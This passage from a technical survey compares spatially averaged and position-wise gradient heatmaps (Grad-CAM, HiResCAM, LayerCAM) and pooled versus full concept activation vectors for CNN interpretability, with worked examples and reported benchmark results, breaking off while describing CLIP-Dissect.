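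To check whether the heatmaps matched the network's behaviour, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and recorded how much the network's score changed. They then compared the patches' ranking by score change with their ranking in the heatmap. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM did slightly better, but both methods were poor at predicting which patches mattered. The test did not include a version of Grad-CAM without the averaging step, so it doesn't measure how much averaging lowers the correlation.

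### Multiplying position by position

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove that step. HiResCAM multiplies each response by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

H(p) = Σ_c g_c(p) f_c(p).

Suppose the last feature map has one channel and four cells, and a fully connected layer computes the score using weights of 2, 0, 1 and −1 for the four cells. The gradient at each cell is its weight. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, which gives (2 + 0 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and uses this value for every cell.

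| Cell | Response | Weight | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The score is 5, which is also the total of the HiResCAM values. The bottom right cell lowered the score by 2, but Grad-CAM gives it a positive value, two thirds as high as the top left cell's. The cell would look like the second most important evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM heatmap, but it would be blank in the HiResCAM heatmap because both methods hide negative values.

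Grad-CAM makes this error because it gives each feature map a single weight, which can only scale the map or flip all its signs. If the mean gradient is positive, every active cell in the channel counts as support for the class, including cells where the same response lowered the class score.

The totals differ too, and the difference has a simple form. For one channel, the HiResCAM values add up to

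Σ_p g(p) f(p) = N × (mean of g) × (mean of f) + N × cov(g, f),

where cov(g, f) is the covariance, which is positive when large gradients and large responses tend to fall in the same cells. Grad-CAM's total is the first term alone, 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3. The missing 2 is the covariance term. In the tomato example, averaging two channels separately hid whether red and round occurred in the same cell. Here it hides whether the channel responded in the cells where the network gave its response the most weight.

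### Where the maps agree, and where they are exact

Averaging the gradients does no harm if they are all equal. This is the case for the final feature maps of a network that ends in GAP and a linear head. If w_c is the head's weight on channel c, raising one response by 1 raises its channel's mean by 1/N and the logit by w_c/N, wherever the response lies. So g_c(p) = w_c/N at every position, and the average a_c has the same value. Both methods therefore give

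G(p) = H(p) = (1/N) Σ_c w_c f_c(p),

which is the class activation map divided by N. Heatmaps are rescaled for display, so the constant factor disappears.

The two maps also agree when a nonlinear head follows GAP, because the score still depends only on the channel means. But the maps do not break down the score in that case, so their agreement does not show that either is right. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which classifies images made from malicious programs, found almost no difference between the two and used only Grad-CAM for its measurements. Its classifier used MobileNetV2, which normally ends in GAP, and if this one did too, that would explain why the maps were so similar.

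Agreement is guaranteed only for the maps that go directly into GAP. Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that normalisation and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and these maps. A ReLU passes back no gradient where its input was negative, so the gradients at its input can differ within a channel. Two people explaining the same ResNet can therefore get identical or different maps, depending on which of these layers they choose.

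HiResCAM is also exact for networks that end in a single fully connected layer, as in the worked example. The score is then

z = Σ_c Σ_p w_c(p) f_c(p) + b,

with a separate weight for every channel and position and the usual constant b. The gradient g_c(p) is w_c(p), so H(p) = Σ_c w_c(p) f_c(p). Adding this up over all positions gives z − b, which means that each cell's value is exactly what it contributed to the score. Grad-CAM replaces w_c(p) with its mean over positions and generally loses this property.

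Cai describes the same result using the Shapley value from game theory, which is a player's average effect on the outcome when players join a game in random order. If the players are the cells and the score is linear in their responses, each cell adds H(p) no matter when it joins, so H(p) is its Shapley value. For a nonlinear network, the HiResCAM values are the Shapley values of a linear approximation to the network, not of the network itself.

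Neither method has a guarantee for networks with other final layers, as Draelos and Carin acknowledge. VGG, for example, has several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. Suppose a later unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. The unit outputs 1 when x = 3, but would output 0 if x were 0. At x = 3, a small change in x has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and HiResCAM assigns x no importance. Multiplying position by position cannot correct for a gradient that is a poor measure of importance.

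Even so, a map's weights should at least predict how small changes in the responses affect the score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) derives the worst-case error in Grad-CAM's predictions. Averaging replaces each channel's gradients with their mean, which removes the differences between positions. The larger these differences are, the larger the worst-case error. In the worked example, raising the bottom right response by 1 lowers the score by 1, while Grad-CAM's weight predicts a rise of 0.5.

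Their own method uses a singular value decomposition to find the spatial pattern that best fits the gradients of all channels together. They prove that its worst-case error is never larger than Grad-CAM's, and that the two are equal only if the best-fitting pattern is flat. HiResCAM keeps every gradient, so it has no such error. The proof covers only small changes, so it does not apply to removing a piece of evidence altogether.

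### What the first comparison found

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines around 20 kinds of object. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer, so HiResCAM was exact and the two methods could differ.

Draelos and Carin first measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. For HiResCAM it was zero for every kind of object. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. They defined the locations used as the weights multiplied by the responses, which is the HiResCAM formula for these networks, so HiResCAM's distance would be zero for any photographs and any weights. The zeros therefore add no evidence for HiResCAM beyond the proof.

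The Grad-CAM results show that the trained weights varied enough across positions for averaging to change the maps. It is hard to say whether 0.63 or 3.03 is a serious error, since the comparison includes no reference value, such as the distance for a random map.

The second measure, overlap, is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outlined object, divided by the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM scored higher than HiResCAM overall, with 31.8 percent against 29.1 on the ResNet and 29.4 against 28.9 on the DenseNet, but the results varied by object. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM led for people by 29.4 to 23.5, while HiResCAM led for trains by 43.0 to 41.5. On the DenseNet, HiResCAM led for birds by 31.4 to 25.4.

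Draelos and Carin also asked 42 online workers to compare 250 pairs of ResNet heatmaps without knowing which method made which. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, giving 3,750 judgements. They chose Grad-CAM's highlight more often than HiResCAM's as the smoother or rounder one for all 20 kinds of object, as the one more focused on the object for 18, and as the bigger one for 16. For dogs, 71 percent of answers named Grad-CAM's highlight as the bigger one and 14 percent named HiResCAM's.

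Averaging can enlarge a highlight because it spreads a channel's importance to every cell where the channel is active. If a channel responds all over a dog but the network gives weight only to its responses near the head, HiResCAM highlights the head and Grad-CAM highlights the whole dog. The clearest exception was potted plants, where HiResCAM's highlight was the bigger one according to 68 percent of answers. In one photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the scene.

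### Overlap with the object is a different question

A viewer who saw only the Grad-CAM picture of that plant would conclude that the network had recognised the plant without using its surroundings. The picture would also score higher for overlap with the object, because all its heat falls there. But it does not show the network's reliance on surroundings, which people often use heatmaps to discover. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map must highlight the tracks, so it will overlap poorly with the train.

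Overlap therefore depends on both where the network found its evidence and how accurately the map shows it. A method can raise its score by moving heat onto the object, regardless of where that evidence was. *Region-CAM* (2025) deliberately does something like this. It spreads heat across neighbouring regions of similar pixels to produce outlines for training segmentation networks, and its outlines match the objects about 5 to 6 points better than those of LayerCAM, a position-wise relative of HiResCAM. For segmentation, the heat should cover the whole object, even if the classifier used only the object's head.

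The same reasoning applies to examples that seem to favour HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin show heatmaps from a network trained to detect abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlights the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall. The HiResCAM heatmaps make more medical sense, but they aren't necessarily faithful, since the network could have used the wrong organ. If it did use the lungs, a radiologist who saw the Grad-CAM heatmaps might wrongly reject it. Two examples also can't show how often the methods highlight different organs.

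Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can establish faithfulness. That standard seems too strict, because it would rule out any evidence about networks such as VGG, for which neither method has a proof. Experiments that change the image and measure the score can also provide evidence, although they have problems too.

### The case for averaging

One argument for averaging is that gradients can be unreliable. Cai notes that they may be noisy or vanish in deep networks, whereas the feature maps preserve the layout of the image. If each gradient were the channel's true weight plus an independent random error, averaging 49 of them would make the typical error seven times smaller. But averaging also removes any real differences between positions, so it helps only if the noise is larger than those differences. With a single fully connected layer, there is no noise to remove because the gradient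 is exactly the weight. The argument therefore applies mainly to networks with several nonlinear layers after the explained one, where HiResCAM also has no guarantee.

A smooth map may also be good enough for finding a large error. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They didn't need to know which cell of the face mattered most to find the problem, which was that 78 percent of the doctors in the training photographs were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they balanced the photographs by gender, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82 to 90 percent.

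Cai's comparison is larger and uses all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. One test multiplies each photograph by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts remain bright, and measures how much of the network's confidence is lost. A small loss is supposed to mean that the heatmap found the important parts. The table also gives the average heat, which is higher for maps that leave more of the photograph visible. Both the loss and the average heat are percentages.

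| Network | Loss, Grad-CAM | Loss, HiResCAM | Heat, Grad-CAM | Heat, HiResCAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 36.4 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 38.9 | 37.8 |
| VGG-16 | 22.7 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 42.2 | 44.2 |

Grad-CAM did slightly better on three of these networks. But in every row, the method that preserved more confidence also left more of the photograph visible. That method's advantage may come from the size of its highlights rather than their placement. Cai mentions a fake method that highlights nearly every pixel equally and scores almost perfectly on this test. Size isn't the only factor, since LayerCAM's maps for ResNet-50 had more heat than either method's, at 37.0, and the network still lost more confidence, at 19.2 percent. The results show that position-wise gradients don't reliably score better on such tests,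 but they are weak evidence that averaging makes a map more faithful.

### Keeping only positive gradients

LayerCAM also works position by position, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

L(p) = Σ_c ReLU(g_c(p)) f_c(p).

In the worked example, LayerCAM's formula gives 6, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 7, although the score was 5. The formula leaves out evidence against the class, and with several channels it can make a cell that counts against the class appear to support it. Suppose that in one cell, channel A has a response of 2 and a gradient of 1, and channel B has a response of 3 and a gradient of −1. The cell's combined contribution is 2 − 3 = −1, so HiResCAM leaves it blank. LayerCAM drops channel B and gives the cell a value of 2.

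LayerCAM keeps spatial detail, but in Cai's examples its heatmaps barely depended on the class being explained. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlighted both animals whether the class was the cat or the dog. It did the same for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid to which the network gave the lowest probability of any class. Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal for the cat and dog classes and almost nothing for the orchid. For the layer Cai used, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical, so the difference came from LayerCAM's treatment of negative gradients, not from averaging.

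*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, notes that papers on gradient-based heatmaps use different benchmarks and that no method is best everywhere. *CAMBench-QR* (2025) tests heatmaps on QR codes, whose structure is known in advance. On a ResNet-50, XGrad-CAM, which uses one weight per channel, scored 0.265 for heat on the large corner squares and 0.061 for heat leaking into the background. LayerCAM scored 0.161 and 0.011, so it put less heat on the corners but leaked much less. In *DD-CAM* (2026), whose tests include CNNs with nonlinear heads, LayerCAM's maps were slightly more compact than those of the paper's own method but preserved less of the network's confidence.

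Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs. Their networks end in GAP, but they computed the heatmaps at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ. In the table, "lift" is the share of heat inside the marked target divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. "Insertion" measures how quickly the class score recovers as pixels are restored, hottest first, to an image stripped of its details. A higher value means a faster recovery.

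| Images and measure | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain scans, lift | 1.65 | 2.02 | 1.67 |
| Brain scans, overlap (%) | 11.8 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| Brain scans, insertion | 0.823 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Photographs, lift | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, overlap (%) | 37.8 | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Photographs, insertion | 0.837 | 0.854 | 0.813 |

On the photographs, ranking the three methods by overlap gives the reverse of their ranking by insertion. LayerCAM covered the objects best but did worst at identifying pixels that restored the score. Its maps for the brain scans hardly changed when the classifier's final layer got random weights. Deletion, which removes the hottest pixels first, ranked the methods in the same order as insertion on both sets. The insertion and deletion tests used only 180 images from each set and created pictures unlike any in training. LayerCAM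 was also at a disadvantage because its designers meant it for earlier layers.

Target size explains part of the pattern. Objects filled 44 percent of a photograph on average, so a diffuse map covered more of the marked box. Tumours filled about 3 percent of a scan, and HiResCAM overlapped them better than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM's lead in Draelos and Carin's experiment may therefore depend on large objects.

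Two kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, filled similar shares of the scans, but HiResCAM's lift was 1.35 for gliomas and 3.74 for meningiomas, so size does not fully explain the differences in lift. Gliomas have blurred edges and cause swelling around them, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may have used signs outside the marked tumour. If so, the low lift for gliomas reflects the evidence the network used rather than a fault in the map.

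Their own method also shows that a heatmap can localise better while keeping less of the gradients. For the photographs, it kept only the strongest spatial pattern, which accounts for about a third of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares). Yet its lift was 1.72, compared with 1.63 at the same layer for HiResCAM, which keeps every gradient.

Averaging seems to do more harm when a heatmap draws on an earlier layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined the 8 by 8 map from the brain-scan network's last convolutional layer with a 30 by 30 map from an earlier one. Adding the earlier map raised the share of scans whose hottest point lay inside the tumour from 25.8 to 43.3 percent when the weights varied over space, but lowered it from 20.5 to 18.7 percent when each channel had a single weight.

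## Should a concept be tested on averaged or unaveraged activations?

A heatmap can show that a network's evidence for "zebra" came from the animal's flank, but not whether that evidence was the stripes, the outline or the colour. Concept-based methods test these possibilities by looking for a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to something a person has named, such as stripes, and then measuring whether a step in that direction raises the score for "zebra". Some give the direction a separate weight at every position of the grid, while others give it one weight per channel.

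### How TCAV scores a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) and a test that uses it, TCAV (testing with CAVs). To find out whether stripes matter to a network, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights are the CAV for stripes. In some of the experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

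The classifier takes a vector as input, so Kim and colleagues flatten the layer's output across height, width and channels. For the 14 by 14 maps of ResNet-50, a CAV has 200,704 weights, one for each channel at each position.

Let v_c(p) be the CAV's weight for channel c at position p, and let g_c(p) be the gradient of the class's logit for one image, as in the last section. The image's sensitivity to the concept is

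S = Σ_c Σ_p g_c(p) v_c(p).

If S is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the logit. The TCAV score of a class is the share of its images for which S is positive, so a score of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" means that the step raises the zebra logit in nine out of ten zebra photographs. Because the score uses only the sign of S, a concept that barely raises the logit in every photograph scores higher than one that raises it greatly in most of them.

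Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. The concepts that passed in two widely used classifiers included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

A CAV can also capture something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The classifier had apparently learned to detect suits and ties from the example pictures of CEOs.

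### A pooled CAV is a restricted full CAV

A pooled CAV has one weight per channel, u_c. The simplest way to get one is to train the classifier on the channel means m_c instead of the full maps. Its score for an image, leaving out the constant, is

Σ_c u_c m_c = Σ_c Σ_p (u_c/N) f_c(p).

The right-hand side is the score of a full CAV with the weight u_c/N at every position. So every pooled CAV is a full CAV whose weights cannot vary over space. On the 14 by 14 maps, this restriction leaves 1,024 free weights out of 200,704.

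Using the pooled weights in the formula for sensitivity gives

S = Σ_c u_c a_c,

where a_c is the mean gradient that Grad-CAM uses as its channel weight. What this leaves out is also familiar. For one channel, the sensitivity to a full CAV is

Σ_p g(p) v(p) = N × (mean of g) × (mean of v) + N × cov(g, v).

Averaging the CAV's weights over space removes the covariance, which measures whether the logit is most sensitive in the cells where the CAV's weights are largest.

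For example, suppose a grid has two cells and one channel, which responds to stripes. If the class score has a gradient of 2 in the left cell and −1 in the right cell, stripes on the left raise the score and stripes on the right lower it.

| Concept | Weight, left cell | Weight, right cell | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes on the left | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
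| Stripes on the right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Averaging turns both vectors into the same vector, with a weight of 0.5 in each cell. TCAV would then count stripes on the right as support for the class.

At the maps that feed directly into global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position, so the covariance is zero and averaging a CAV's weights leaves the sensitivity unchanged. If a linear head follows, the gradient is also the same for every image, so all images have the same sensitivity to a given CAV and its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The choice between full and pooled CAVs therefore matters most at earlier layers and in networks that don't end with global average pooling.

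### Concepts in particular places

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces a synthetic dataset called Elements to test whether CAVs can encode location. Each image contains four objects, and each object has a colour, a shape and a texture, among other properties. A network trained on these images must detect classes such as "striped triangles". Detecting stripes and triangles separately is not enough, because the stripes might be on a square and the triangle might have spots. The earlier tomato example has the same problem, since red and round must occur in the same place. One version of the dataset adds classes that also depend on the object's location, such as "striped triangles on the left".

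To see where a CAV has its weight, Nicolson and colleagues compute its spatial norm at each position:

‖v(p)‖ = √(Σ_c v_c(p)²).

Squaring stops positive and negative weights from cancelling, as they could in a plain average over channels. A pooled CAV has the same norm at every position by construction, but the norms of a full CAV can vary, and they followed the position of the concept in the example pictures. The norms were uniform on average when the red objects could be anywhere in the picture, but when all of them were on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero on the right. For ImageNet photographs, where the position of objects isn't controlled, Nicolson and colleagues greyed out either the middle or the edges of the example pictures, and the norms changed accordingly.

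These maps show what the CAV encodes, but not whether the network's decision depends on location. The decision depends on location only if the gradients also differ between positions, which TCAV can test. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the concepts "striped", "triangle", "striped left" and "triangle left" all had high scores. The scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The network was therefore not translation invariant for these concepts, which is consistent with the class being defined by location.

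A score that does not differ from chance does not prove that stripes on the right have no effect. The experiment shows that full CAVs can detect dependence on location. It does not show how common that dependence is, because the network had to learn left from right to do its task. For ordinary ImageNet classes, Nicolson and colleagues show a few examples, including the anemone fish, in which the "edges" and "middle" versions of a concept scored on opposite sides of the random baseline. They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so its frequency is unknown. Scores also varied by location in a ResNet-50 trained on Elements and, to a much smaller degree, in a vision transformer.

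A pooled CAV could not represent these differences directly. If moving a striped object from left to right only shifts the responses within each map, the channel means stay the same, and a classifier trained on them would learn the same vector for "striped left" as for "striped right", apart from noise. The vectors could differ if some channels respond only near one border, because the active channels would then indicate position. But the weights would not show which side each channel responds to, and a map of spatial norms would still be flat.

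### Dark corners in skin images

Nicolson and colleagues also applied CAVs to a ResNet-50 that they trained to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. They tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three possible shortcuts: rulers, dark borders and the dark corners left by a circular lens opening. Each concept had 70 example images and 30 different sets of negative images.

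For the clinical concepts, the spatial norms were highest in the centre, where the lesion is. In the earlier layers, the CAV for dark corners had high norms in the corners, and the CAV for dark borders had high norms along the top. Checking these locations is useful because lesions can also contain dark patches. A pooled CAV gives darkness the same weight everywhere, so it might fail to distinguish a dark lesion from a dark border, whereas a full CAV can give darkness more weight at the edge than in the centre.

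The norms also led Nicolson and colleagues to suspect that the example images were biased towards one side. If dark borders can appear on any side, a CAV with most of its weight at the top represents them poorly. The team flipped the images at random and retrained the CAVs. Accuracy improved, but the norms for dark borders remained lopsided in most layers. A pooled CAV would not have had lopsided weights, but it also would not have revealed the possible bias in the examples.

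Knowing where the CAVs' weight lay did not establish what the network used. The evidence that it relied on dark corners was weak. Rulers appeared to make a melanoma prediction more likely at one layer and less likely at a later one, although the CAVs for the two layers were almost equally accurate.

With random negative images, the CAVs for clinical concepts were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Using images labelled as lacking the feature as negatives raised this to 60 to 75 percent, but then CAVs with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this happened because both had the same negative images. They conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

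Pooling would not solve what Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement, in which the CAVs for different concepts are similar. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The channel means for "red" and "triangle" would be associated in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score misleading because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. This is not quite conclusive, because every red object in this dataset is a triangle, so the network could use red as additional evidence without making any mistakes.

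### Noise and the case for pooling

The same experiments also give a reason to average. For stripes in a late layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, each CAV had an uneven map of spatial norms, and the pattern changed with the negative images. The norms became uniform only after Nicolson and colleagues averaged them over many CAVs. Someone who trained a single CAV and saw high norms in the upper right might conclude that the network detects stripes there, when the pattern came from the choice of random negative images.

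Such patterns are expected when a classifier has far more weights than examples. In the last grid of ResNet-50, a full CAV has about 100,000 weights, so many vectors can separate a few hundred images equally well, and chance determines which one the classifier finds. A pooled CAV has 2,048 weights in that layer and cannot represent an accidental preference for a corner.

Averaging also needs much less memory. The 14 by 14 maps of 500 random images take up about 400 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format, whereas their means take up about 2 megabytes.

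But the noise can also be reduced without pooling. Averaging CAVs trained with different negative images makes accidental patterns fade, while a consistent pattern, such as the high norms for dark corners, remains. Another option is to replace the classifier with a simpler calculation, such as the "pattern CAV" of Frederik Pahde and colleagues, which divides the covariance between the activations and the concept labels by the variance of the labels. With labels of 0 and 1, this equals the mean activation of the images with the concept minus that of the images without it. The pattern CAV captures a concept's direction better than classifier weights do when the activations are noisy, and it can keep a separate value for every position.

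Pooling only if the averaged norms are flat across cells is a sensible but incomplete safeguard, because the norm doesn't show how the weight is distributed among channels. Suppose a CAV has weights of 1 and 0 for channels A and B in the left cell, and 0 and 1 in the right cell. The norm is 1 in both cells, but pooling would change the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 in both cells.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, studied ways to repair classifiers that rely on a misleading feature, such as a watermark that happens to be more opaque in pictures of smiling people. One method, P-ClArC, computes a CAV for the misleading feature and adds a step to the network that sets every image's activations to the same value along the CAV's direction. Delzer and Bender tuned whether the CAV used the full maps, the maximum of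 each map or the mean of each map.

The full maps generally gave the largest improvements, but the difference from maxima or means was usually insignificant. This mildly supports keeping positions, but it is also evidence that pooling often does little harm. However, the experiment could not easily have detected a small difference. To mimic scarce medical data, most validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, and Delzer and Bender found that validation results did not reliably predict performance on new images.

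The misleading features also varied in how much position should matter. The watermark was always in the lower right corner, where a full CAV could concentrate its weights. In microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, the misleading feature was a colour cast over the whole picture, which a mean captures well. An overall comparison may hide such differences. Repairing a network also differs from explaining it, since a CAV can help remove a watermark's influence without showing where the watermark was.

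### Pooling the vector but keeping the map

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, pool the CAV and still show where a concept appears. They subtract the mean activations of random images from those of the concept images and then average the result over space. Because every step is linear, averaging the maps first would give the same vector. (A classifier trained on means does not generally learn the spatial average of one trained on full maps.)

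The pooled weights u_c then produce a concept map for any image:

M(p) = ReLU(Σ_c u_c f_c(p)).

Before the ReLU, this is the formula for a class activation map, with the concept's weights in place of the class's. The mean of these pre-ReLU values over all positions is the pooled CAV's score for the image. De Santis and colleagues rescale the map using typical values from the concept images and random images, so that maps of different photographs are comparable.

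The map can show that the stripes in a photograph are on the left, even though the CAV does not encode position. For many purposes it is better to leave position out of the CAV, since "striped" means the same thing wherever the stripes are. But the map depends only on the activations, not on the class, so it does not show whether stripes on the left affect the class score differently from stripes on the right.

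Visual-TCAV separately measures a concept's effect on the class. It uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from all-zero feature maps to the actual ones. This helps with the flat regions that caused trouble for HiResCAM. For example, the unit in the last section rises until its input reaches 1 and then levels off, so its gradient is zero at an input of 3. Integrated gradients still assign that input a contribution of 1, because the path from 0 to 3 includes the rise. Visual-TCAV computes these contributions for every channel and position, keeps the positive ones and rescales them. It then weights them by the pooled CAV and the concept map and sums the results.

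The result reflects how much a concept matters and applies to single images, unlike a TCAV score. When a network mistook an ox in one photograph for a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. The contributions keep their positions until the final sum, so opposite effects on the left and right do not cancel beforehand, as they can in a pooled TCAV test, but the final number doesn't show which side the evidence came from.

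To validate Visual-TCAV, De Santis and colleagues trained networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. In some versions of the dataset, a share of the pictures carried a letter in a coloured square that gave away the class. They then tested the networks on pictures with the wrong letter, where a drop in accuracy meant that the network had relied on the letter. As accuracy fell, the Visual-TCAV values fell for the cucumber and the zebra and rose for C and T, the letters that marked cucumbers and taxis. The networks made little use of Z, the letter for zebras, and its value was close to zero in the network trained only on pictures with letters. Ordinary TCAV gave high scores to both objects and letters in most of the networks trained with letters.

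This is good evidence for measuring the size of an effect and not only its sign. It does not test pooling, because the letters appeared at random locations and the networks ended in global average pooling. A concept tied to one part of the image, such as dark corners, would have been a harder case.

### Treating each position as an example

A full CAV preserves spatial information by giving each position its own weights. Another way to preserve it is to treat the activations at each position as a separate example. ResNet-50's 14 by 14 maps then provide 196 examples per image, each with 1,024 numbers. A direction learned from these examples has one weight per channel, like a pooled CAV, but applying it at each position produces a map of scores.

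Computing a weighted sum in each cell improves on a pooled CAV only if a nonlinear step comes before any averaging. That step could be a threshold or the ReLU that distinguished the tomato from the red wall and white ball.

Net2Vec, which Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi published in 2018, works this way with concepts that people have outlined in photographs. It learns one weight per channel so that a weighted combination of thresholded feature maps matches the outline. Other methods find concepts without labels. Ruihan Zhang and colleagues, for example, stack the activations from all positions of many images into one table, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. They then approximate it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One contains a short list of directions, and the other contains the strength of each direction at each position. These strengths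 can be laid out as a map.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to the early layers of an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. If x is the vector of responses at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,

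where b is a constant vector, d_i is a learned direction and f_i(x) is the strength of that direction at this position. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at or near zero. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with strong responses because most positions, such as plain background, produce weak ones.

Researchers had already found channels in this network that respond to curves at particular orientations, but there were gaps between those orientations. Gorton tested the new directions on artificial curves, and some of them filled several of the gaps. The network's information about these curves was spread over several channels.

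The autoencoder also separated signals that one channel had combined. Researchers had described a channel that responded to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder mainly split it into one direction for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the third direction weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the third was at least partly a product of the training settings.

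Channel means would be a poor starting point for this kind of analysis. A single position in an early layer usually has at most one curve, so a few directions can describe the activations there well. A whole photograph can contain curves in every orientation, and averaging would mix them all. The advantage of using unaveraged activations is probably smaller in late layers, where each position already depends on much of the image.

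Gorton gives examples, not a systematic comparison. In two of the five layers, the autoencoder also received only the channels from filters of one size. Later experiments on one of these layers showed that many directions span channels from filters of different sizes, so the original analysis may have missed part of what the network represented.

### Rules about how parts fit together

Once each concept has its own map, an explanation can describe where concepts are relative to one another. Suppose that in a 7 by 7 grid the map for eyes peaks in row 2, the map for the nose in row 4 and the map for the mouth in row 6. If the eyes and mouth swap places and the strength of every response stays the same, the mean of each map doesn't change. But "the eyes are above the nose" is true before the swap and false after it, so the three means alone can't show whether it is true.

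Johannes Rabold and colleagues used such statements in 2020 to explain CNNs that distinguished ordinary faces from scrambled ones, whose eyes, nose and mouth were in the wrong places. They trained detectors for these parts on the networks' feature maps and turned the detected positions into facts such as "the nose is above the mouth". A program that learns logical rules then searched for combinations of these facts that reproduced the networks' answers. A list of the parts present would not have distinguished the two kinds of picture, because both contain the same parts.

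The rules matched the networks' answers closely, but this does not prove that the networks followed the same steps. A network might detect a scrambled face from skin in an unexpected place, and a rule about the nose and mouth would usually give the same answer. The rules also depend on how accurately the detectors find the parts. A late channel may already respond only to correctly arranged faces, in which case its mean alone could predict the network's answer. Someone who saw only that mean would know that the network had accepted the face, but not that the nose's position had affected the decision.

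## Can a channel be described from its mean activation?

Automatic labelling starts from a channel, rather than from a chosen concept as a CAV does, and searches for a word or phrase, such as "stripes" or "bathroom", that describes what the channel detects. People then don't have to inspect thousands of channels by eye. Most labelling methods first reduce each feature map to a single number, usually its spatial mean, and most tests of the labels do the same.

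### Matching means to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced a method that later studies often use as a baseline. It requires the network, a set of probe images and a list of candidate concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The images don't need labels because the method uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to measure how well text fits a picture.

CLIP-Dissect first uses CLIP to score every probe image against every concept. It then runs the probe images through the network under study and records the spatial mean of each feature map. This gives each channel a list of means, one per image, and each concept a list of CLIP scores for the same images. CLIP-Dissect labels each channel with the concept whose list best matches the channel's.

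Oikarinen and Weng tried four ways to measure the match. Ordinary cosine similarity did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the channel. The best measure uses only B, the 100 images with the highest means. In simplified form, it gives concept t the score

s(t) = log p(t | B) − log p(t),

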